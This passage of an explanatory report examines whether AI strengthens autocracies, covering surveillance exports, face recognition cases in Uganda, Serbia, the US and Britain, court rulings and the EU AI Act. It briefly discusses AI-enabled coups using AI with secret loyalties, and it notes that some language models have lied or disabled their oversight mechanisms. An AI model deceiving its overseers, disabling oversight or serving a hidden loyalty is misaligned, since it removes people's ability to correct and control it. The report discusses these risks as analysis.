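Very long lock-in would require that developers know how to give AI stable goals, that the AI control enough force, and that no outside power be able to interfere. The argument shows that such lock-in may be technically possible, but not that today's surveillance states are heading toward it.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) study a nearer danger in *AI-Enabled Coups*. A small group could seize power using AI that is loyal to one leader, AI with secret loyalties built in, or exclusive access to the most capable systems. They propose that developers build AI that obeys the law and refuses to help with a coup. Such AI could preserve part of the check that soldiers and clerks provide now, though a ruler who controlled the developers would presumably demand a different design.

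### Lasting longer and lasting forever

Most current evidence is about whether AI makes autocracies somewhat harder to resist, and making them permanent would require a far larger effect. A dictatorship with a 4% chance of ending each year lasts 25 years on average, close to the recent average for dictatorships. If AI cut that risk by a quarter, about as much as face recognition weakened the effect of good weather on protests in China, the average would rise to 33 years. For an even chance of lasting a thousand years, the yearly risk would have to fall to about 0.07%, nearly 60 times lower than it is now.

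Researchers haven't measured anything close to this. But their measurements mostly concern cameras, simple rules and older models, so they can't rule out a large change once AI can replace most officials and soldiers. Similarly, Pei's evidence that China has needed millions of informants doesn't show that it always will.

Roberts and Pan doubt that more capable AI will favour only rulers. Roberts expects a "cat and mouse game", as happened with the printing press and social media, in which activists adopt the new tools and learn to avoid the government's. Pan adds that AI makes text so easy to produce that governments may have much more to search, and nobody knows whether searching will become easier or harder overall. These are good reasons to doubt confident predictions, but they are less reassuring about AI that could use force, because a new way of writing posts would not protect a crowd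 from armed robots.

Weber also doubts that AI will make the Chinese Communist Party permanently dominant. He thinks people will remain inventive, and that no number of robots could contain the unrest if the party failed to deliver prosperity. He adds that the AI may not obey. Some language models have lied or disabled their oversight mechanisms, and police who don't understand a complex system may trust it too much. Disobedient AI would be a problem for a dictator, but it would not necessarily return power to the public.

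A milder kind of lock-in can happen without any advance in AI. Carrozza and colleagues point out that once a government has connected face recognition to a national identity database, removing it is politically and practically difficult, even for a later government that never wanted it. The new government inherits the cameras, the contracts and a police force that is used to the system.

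## How the systems spread, and what the law has limited

Governments can buy AI surveillance from companies in many countries instead of developing it themselves. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues counted 1,636 cross-border sales of the technology between 2008 and 2021. The sellers came from 36 countries and the buyers from 136. Chinese companies made 250 of the sales and American companies 215.

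Customs records have no category for AI, so the economists built their count from company announcements and news reports. According to the 2025 version of the study, they began with about 1,300 sources used in a 2019 report on AI surveillance by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Software picked out the seller, the buyer and the year, and research assistants checked each text, which left 313 confirmed deals. The team then searched the websites and press coverage of every company in the report. To avoid relying only on companies that had already attracted criticism, they did the same for surveillance companies in a financial database that lists 2,878 of them. To test the software, they read 206 texts about Google that it had rejected and found only two missed deals.

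The count leaves out unannounced sales. American firms may be more likely than Chinese ones to keep quiet about selling to a dictator, but excluding American sales from the comparison barely changed the results. The wide variation between deals is a bigger problem. They include a Huawei "safe city" in Laos and security equipment that the German company Bosch supplied for a bridge in China, and some of the buyers are private companies. The economists know the price of only about 5% of the deals, so the study shows how widely the technology has spread but not how much of it any government has.

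### Who buys from China

The economists divided the 100 largest economies into mature democracies and the rest, using a standard score of political institutions. These are the average numbers of deals per importing country:

| Seller | Mature democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| All countries | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Mature democracies made more than twice as many purchases of surveillance AI in total, partly because they tend to be richer. Beraja and colleagues report that autocracies and weak democracies are "more likely" to import it, but they mean relative to other advanced technology, such as robots and genetic products. After accounting for wealth and distance, autocracies and weak democracies were about four percentage points less likely than mature democracies to buy other advanced technology from a given country,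 but only about half a point less likely to buy surveillance AI.

The evidence is clearer that China's exports of surveillance AI favor autocracies and weak democracies. China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to one of these countries than to a mature democracy, compared with its exports of other advanced technology. The estimate is imprecise, with a range of about 2 to 42 points. American exports showed no such pattern.

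Chinese foreign aid does not seem to explain the difference, since countries that received more of it were not noticeably more likely to buy. American export bans do not explain much either. Of the 23 American companies in the data, only IBM, Microsoft and Google had announced limits on such sales, the first in 2018. China's tilt was already present in deals made before 2018, although it was smaller and less certain. Chinese companies may offer lower prices or products that suit these governments better, but the study could not test either explanation.

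### Imports in years of unrest

Chinese prefectures bought more face recognition after unrest, and governments abroad seem to behave similarly. Autocracies and weak democracies were 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to import surveillance AI from China in a year when unrest was one standard deviation above normal. The economists found no such pattern in mature democracies, or in imports of other advanced technology or American surveillance AI. Imports of Chinese weapons did rise similarly.

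Imports had not been rising before the unrest, which Beraja and colleagues take as a sign that the unrest caused the purchases. That is plausible, but the data are yearly, so a contract signed in March is counted alongside protests that began in October, even though it couldn't have been a response to them. "Unrest" is also a broad category, covering 18 million events worldwide, including threats, investigations and expressions of disapproval as well as protests.

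The study then examines elections, using an index that covers, among other things, whether the opposition could run, whether the media were biased and whether monitors were present. Among 46 autocracies and weak democracies, the index fell more between the mid-2000s and about 2020 in those that bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest.

The economists suggest that the imports and the decline in election quality may be "joint outcomes" of a move towards tighter control, so the link between them does not show that the cameras damaged the elections. A president determined to stay in office may buy cameras, harass the opposition and expel election monitors, and he could do the last two without the cameras. The figures for American technology support this reading, because elections also got worse in autocracies and weak democracies that bought American surveillance AI during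 unrest, although that estimate is less certain.

They also compared how many of these countries later became consolidated democracies. Only one of the 21 that had imported more than the median amount from China during unrest did so, compared with five of the 23 that had imported less. This difference could be due to chance, since a split at least this uneven would occur nearly one time in five if the six democracies were distributed randomly among the 44 countries.

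### Ready-made systems and hybrid regimes

The trade study groups weak democracies with autocracies. Carrozza and colleagues argue that the difference between the two matters most. They expect AI surveillance to have its largest effect in hybrid regimes, which hold elections but lack the full checks of a democracy.

Their reasoning starts with China, which built its system over decades by adding digital tools to a human network that already reached into everyday life. Governments without such a network used to have no practical way to monitor their whole populations, but they can now buy cameras, software and a control centre as one package. Established autocracies have less need for it. Myanmar's military rulers have an obvious use for the technology, but the researchers write that the governments of Sri Lanka, the Philippines and Indonesia are also interested, usually citing public order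 or modernisation.

A weak point in the argument is that the package includes equipment but not people. If China's surveillance depends mainly on people, as Pei found, a buyer may get much less control than China does. But a hybrid regime may not need as much control. To win an unfair election, it only has to obstruct a few hundred organisers and reporters, and Moscow's police have shown that a list and some cameras are enough to do that.

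Uganda is one of the better documented buyers. Its police bought a camera network from Huawei for a reported $126 million. In November 2020, two months before an election, the arrest of the opposition candidate Bobi Wine set off protests in which at least 54 people died, most of them shot by security forces. Police later said that they had arrested more than 800 people, and that the cameras, with face and number-plate recognition, had helped them track down suspects. The Wall Street Journal had reported in 2019 that Huawei technicians helped Ugandan officers get into Wine's encrypted messages. Huawei denied this. If the report is right, Huawei supplied some of the expertise the police lacked, as well as the equipment.

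Uganda's government, which holds elections, used an imported system against its opponents. But President Yoweri Museveni had been in power since 1986, long before face recognition was on the market, and in 2020 his government relied mainly on soldiers and live ammunition. The case is therefore good evidence that imported systems help with repression, but not that they turn a hybrid regime into an autocracy.

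In Serbia, a similar purchase had a different result. The interior ministry announced in 2019 that it would install about 1,000 Huawei face-recognition cameras in Belgrade. Activists mapped the cameras, and the data protection commissioner rejected the ministry's risk assessment. In 2021 and again in 2022, the government withdrew draft laws that would have allowed police to use live face recognition, which left police with the cameras but no clear legal authority to use them for that purpose. Hybrid regimes still have some independent institutions, which can stop a government from using a system it has bought.

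Those institutions need a law to apply. Biometric Update's *Smart city projects in 11 African countries reveal major digital authoritarianism risks* describes a study of camera networks with face or number-plate recognition. Almost all the countries lacked specific laws on public cameras, face recognition or AI. They had bought the systems from companies such as Huawei and Hikvision, often with Chinese loans. Companies outside China also supply such projects. According to CIVICUS, an international alliance of civil society groups, the Thai province of Phuket hired a British company for a system that connects video analysis to international databases of wanted people.

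Established democracies also use these technologies at home. *The ‘Authoritarian Use of Technology’* (2026), by the London campaign group Privacy International, is organised by technology instead of by type of government. Its examples of authoritarian uses of face recognition come from Brazil, Israel and the occupied Palestinian territories, and Britain. The chapter on spyware covers Poland, Greece and the American immigration service alongside Egypt, Sudan and Saudi Arabia. Another chapter covers software that copies the contents of people's phones, with cases involving activists, journalists and migrants. The paper collects examples of abuse, so it cannot show how common such abuse is.

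### Immigration enforcement in the United States

In March 2025 the news site Axios reported that the US State Department was starting a programme called "Catch and Revoke". Officials would use AI to help review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students and cancel the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas or other designated terrorist groups. Later that month the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said he might already have revoked more than 300 visas. He did not say how many of the visa holders the software had identified.

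Long-standing immigration law gives the State Department broad discretion to revoke visas. It also allows the government to deport a foreigner whose presence the secretary of state reasonably believes could have serious consequences for foreign policy. Rubio argued that nobody has a right to a visa and that the country need not admit students who come to disrupt its universities.

Critics answered that the government was punishing lawful speech. Their best-known example is Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student near Boston who had co-written a student newspaper article criticising her university's response to the war in Gaza. Masked agents arrested her in the street in March 2025, and she spent about six weeks in detention.

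Associations of academics sued. At the trial in July 2025, an official of the Department of Homeland Security testified that analysts had gone through more than 5,000 names, most of them from Canary Mission, a website that publishes profiles of critics of Israel. The analysts then wrote reports on between 100 and 200 people. This looks more like the lists in Moscow and Delhi than like a model searching for hidden extremists, although here a private group had compiled most of the names.

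In September 2025 the judge, William Young, ruled that officials had violated the constitutional right to free speech. He found that they had set out to frighten foreign students and academics into silence by making examples of a few, and that this had chilled speech. Several professors had testified that they had stopped writing, travelling or protesting. AI may have contributed to this effect mainly through the announcement that it was reading everyone's posts.

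Immigration agents also use face recognition in the street. In June 2025 the news site 404 Media revealed an app called Mobile Fortify, which lets an agent photograph someone with a phone and compare the face with government records, including pictures taken at the border. The app can return a name, nationality and immigration status. According to internal documents the site later obtained, people cannot refuse a scan, and the government keeps the photographs for 15 years, even those of American citizens. Illinois and Chicago alleged in a January 2026 lawsuit that agents had used the app more than 100,000 times.

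The department says the app is a lawful way to identify people during enforcement. No federal statute specifically covers this use of face recognition, so the department relies on general immigration powers. Critics object to the lack of consent and to how much agents trust the result. Bennie Thompson, a Democratic congressman, said officials had told his staff that a match could outweigh a birth certificate.

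That would be a serious mistake, because the app reportedly searches about 200 million pictures. Even if each picture had only a one in 100 million chance of a false match, a full search would produce two false matches on average. An agent who sees only the best match cannot tell that it belongs to a stranger.

### Live face recognition in Britain

When British police use live face recognition, a camera on a van or lamppost scans everyone who passes, and officers nearby stop anyone whose face matches one on a watchlist. London's Metropolitan Police credit the technology with 2,100 arrests since 2024, according to The Record's *UK court determines police use of live facial recognition legal*.

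SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports on a six-month pilot with fixed cameras in Croydon, south London. More than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests, about one for every 2,700 passers-by. The force planned to put similar cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026.

*London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) describes another trial that went badly, in which railway police spent £320,000 to scan more than 500,000 faces. The system made one false match and did not lead directly to any arrests. That is a very low false-positive rate, but even a very accurate system achieves little if hardly anyone on its watchlist passes the cameras.

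The government argues that the technology catches dangerous people. In the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, calls it the biggest breakthrough of its kind since DNA matching. According to the announcement, those arrested in Croydon included suspects wanted for rape and kidnapping, and recorded crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the year before. The arrests are good evidence that the cameras find wanted people, but the fall in crime is weaker evidence of their effect, because crime may also have fallen in places without them.

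According to the same announcement, police at the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them for breaching their conditions. Many people would consider such checks worthwhile, but they show that a watchlist can include people whom police do not already want to arrest, so the rules on who goes on it matter a great deal. *Facial recognition technology keeps making the same mistakes*, by INCLO, a network of civil liberties organisations, notes that journalists have found children as young as 12 on British watchlists.

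### What the High Court decided

No British statute deals specifically with police face recognition, so police rely on their general powers, together with data protection, equality and human rights law. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used face recognition unlawfully, partly because the force's rules left officers too free to choose whom to look for and where.

The Metropolitan Police wrote a stricter policy in September 2024, and the High Court upheld it in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026). The policy allows live face recognition only in crime hotspots, to protect major events and important sites, or where missing people are likely to be or intelligence suggests a wanted person will be. Senior officers must authorise each use and consider whether it could deter people from lawful protest. The system must immediately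 delete the biometric data of anyone it does not match.

One claimant, Shaun Thompson, is a Black community worker whom the system had matched to a picture of his brother. Officers questioned him near London Bridge and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. The other, Silkie Carlo, directs Big Brother Watch. Both argued that the policy still allowed police to put cameras in almost any busy place. The judges disagreed, because under the policy police select hotspots by crime data and intelligence, not by the number of people who pass.

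The ruling was narrower than its headlines suggested. The judges decided that the written rules are clear enough to prevent arbitrary use, which doesn't establish that officers follow them. They stressed that they were not deciding whether face recognition is a good way to police. The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate, and they brought no separate claim under equality law. Starkey (2026) reported in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* that the claimants planned to appeal.

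Police have since started using face recognition in ways that this policy was not written for. In November 2026 the force began a trial in which 100 officers can scan a person's face with a handheld device. Big Brother Watch (2026) objected that this permits intrusive scans without consent. The trial also lets each officer choose whom to scan, the kind of discretion that worried the Court of Appeal. IBTimes UK's *UK Home Office Plans Facial Recognition Rollout To Target Unlawful Re-Entry* (2026) reports that the government is considering live face recognition for immigration enforcement at transport hubs and public events.

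The government now accepts that the law needs to be clearer. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) promises a statute with specific powers and duties, and a single oversight body. Police would have to base each use on intelligence, and independent testers would have to check the technology for bias. If a force broke the rules, the oversight body could ask a court to stop it from using the technology. Meanwhile, the government is spending £11 million to triple the number of facial recognition vans.

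Critics object to this order of events. Big Brother Watch had asked the police to stop until Parliament had legislated, SC Media reports. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). But he noted that it does not yet explain how police will judge necessity and proportionality, or which safeguards Parliament will write into the law and which ones ministers will leave to a code of practice. The government had not yet put the bill before Parliament when he wrote on 17 November.

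### Glukhin v. Russia

The European Convention on Human Rights also binds Britain and the EU countries. The leading judgment on face recognition under the convention is *Glukhin v. Russia*, which the European Court of Human Rights issued in July 2023.

In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist who was facing prison for peaceful protests. The figure held a banner about the case. Police found pictures of the journey on Telegram, identified Glukhin, and arrested him in the metro a week after the protest. A court fined him 20,000 roubles, about €280, for not notifying the authorities of a one-man demonstration that used a "quickly assembled object".

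The European judges unanimously found that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression. Because he had endangered nobody and his offence was minor, they held that using such an intrusive technology against a peaceful protester was not necessary in a democratic society. They added that any government using face recognition needs detailed rules and strong safeguards against abuse, especially if it identifies people in real time.

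Glukhin could not prove that police had used face recognition, because Russian law didn't require them to record its use. The judges inferred that they had, because police had found him so quickly and the government offered no other explanation. This inference may matter as much as the rest of the judgment, since few people who suspect a camera has identified them can prove it.

The ruling does not ban police face recognition. A government could still argue that using it to find a murderer is necessary, and the High Court upheld the London policy partly because it has the kind of detailed rules that Russia lacked. The ruling also did not protect protesters in Moscow. Russia had left the convention in September 2022 and passed a law against carrying out the European court's new judgments, and its police have continued to use the metro cameras against dissenters.

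### The EU's AI Act

The European Union went further in its AI Act of 2024, which bans some uses of AI outright. Three of the bans bear directly on AI surveillance:

| Practice | What the Act bans | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Live biometric identification | Police use in public places | Finding particular victims or missing people; preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack; finding suspects in listed crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years |
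| Social scoring | Scoring people over time by their behaviour or character, if they then suffer in an unrelated context or out of proportion to what they did | Lawful assessments for a specific purpose, such as a credit check based on relevant financial data |
| Inferring sensitive traits | Using biometric data to infer a person's race, political opinions, union membership, religion or sexual orientation | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric data, including some police work |

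Even when an exception applies, police may not use live identification until their country has passed a law permitting it. They also need approval from a court or an independent authority for each use. In an emergency they can start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours, and if it is refused they must stop and delete the data. A British deployment that scans a shopping street for anyone on a long watchlist would probably not meet these conditions, and neither would a search under Hungary's Pride law for people who committed an infraction by attending a banned march.

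The ban covers only live identification, which leaves a large gap. It doesn't apply if police record a demonstration and search the footage the next day, yet it makes little difference to a protester whether police identify her on the day or a week later. The Act treats such searches as high-risk, sets separate rules for them, and does not allow police to make them without any connection to a crime. But where taking part in the protest is itself an offence, police can easily find that connection.

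The ban on inferring traits would presumably cover a camera that labels passers-by as Uyghur, though the exception for police data leaves room for dispute. The ban covers only biometric data, so it does not apply to software that infers someone's religion from her posts or purchases. None of the Act applies to systems used only for military or national security purposes, and national security is the reason governments most often give for watching their opponents. The Act also does not stop a European company from exporting a system that would be illegal at home.

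The bans have applied since February 2025, and authorities have been able to fine violators since August 2025. Fines for companies can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but each country decides whether its public bodies can be fined. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying many of them, to as late as December 2027.

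### Whether officials follow the rules

Most of these safeguards depend on a person checking the machine, officials deleting data, or an auditor reading the records. The evidence on all three is patchy, and much of it is discouraging.

Human review catches some errors but misses many. Researchers from the University of Essex observed six of London's early trials, in 2018 and 2019, in which the system produced 42 matches. Officers rejected 16 as not credible and tried to stop the other 26 people, but lost four in the crowd. Of the 22 they stopped, 14 were the wrong person. The software has improved greatly since then, so the error rate is out of date, but officers still have difficulty spotting false matches. The system flags strangers because they look like someone on the list, so a person checking the match is especially likely to make the same mistake. Thompson's brother is an extreme example.

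Officials may also loosen a setting that makes a system less useful to them. The National Physical Laboratory tested the software British police used to search stored photographs for the Home Office. At one setting, the software returned a false match for 0.04% of white people, 4% of Asian people and 5.5% of Black people. Liberty Investigates, a group of investigative journalists, obtained documents showing that police leaders had ordered a higher threshold for a match to reduce this bias. Forces complained that the share of searches producing a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%, and the leaders reversed the order. The government says it has since tested a replacement without this bias, which forces can introduce from 2027.

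In the United States, many police departments tell officers not to arrest anyone based only on a facial recognition match. The Washington Post reported in January 2025 that, of 23 departments whose detailed records it examined, 15 had made arrests without independent evidence linking the suspect to the crime. The newspaper was looking for failures, and most departments would not provide enough detail to check, so the true proportion could be higher or lower.

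Deletion rules work best when software carries them out. The London system discards unmatched faces automatically, so officers don't have to remember to delete them. In 2012 the High Court ruled that police could not indefinitely keep photographs taken in police stations of people who had not been convicted. More than a decade later, the biometrics commissioner found that forces were still keeping and using such photographs, partly because their computer systems made it hard to match them with the outcomes of cases. Police can search these collections by face, so someone arrested by mistake can remain in every later search.

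Audits depend on what officials write down, as the vague reasons in Flock's search records show. Sania and colleagues note that researchers evaluating live face recognition in Britain found that operators had wide discretion and that procedures differed between deployments. Webster still saw differences between police forces in 2026. *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the British data protection regulator called on forces in August to follow its recommendations for managing the data. The regulator can at least inspect the police and publish its findings, but Webster has asked whether the new watchdog will have enough money and expertise to do the same.
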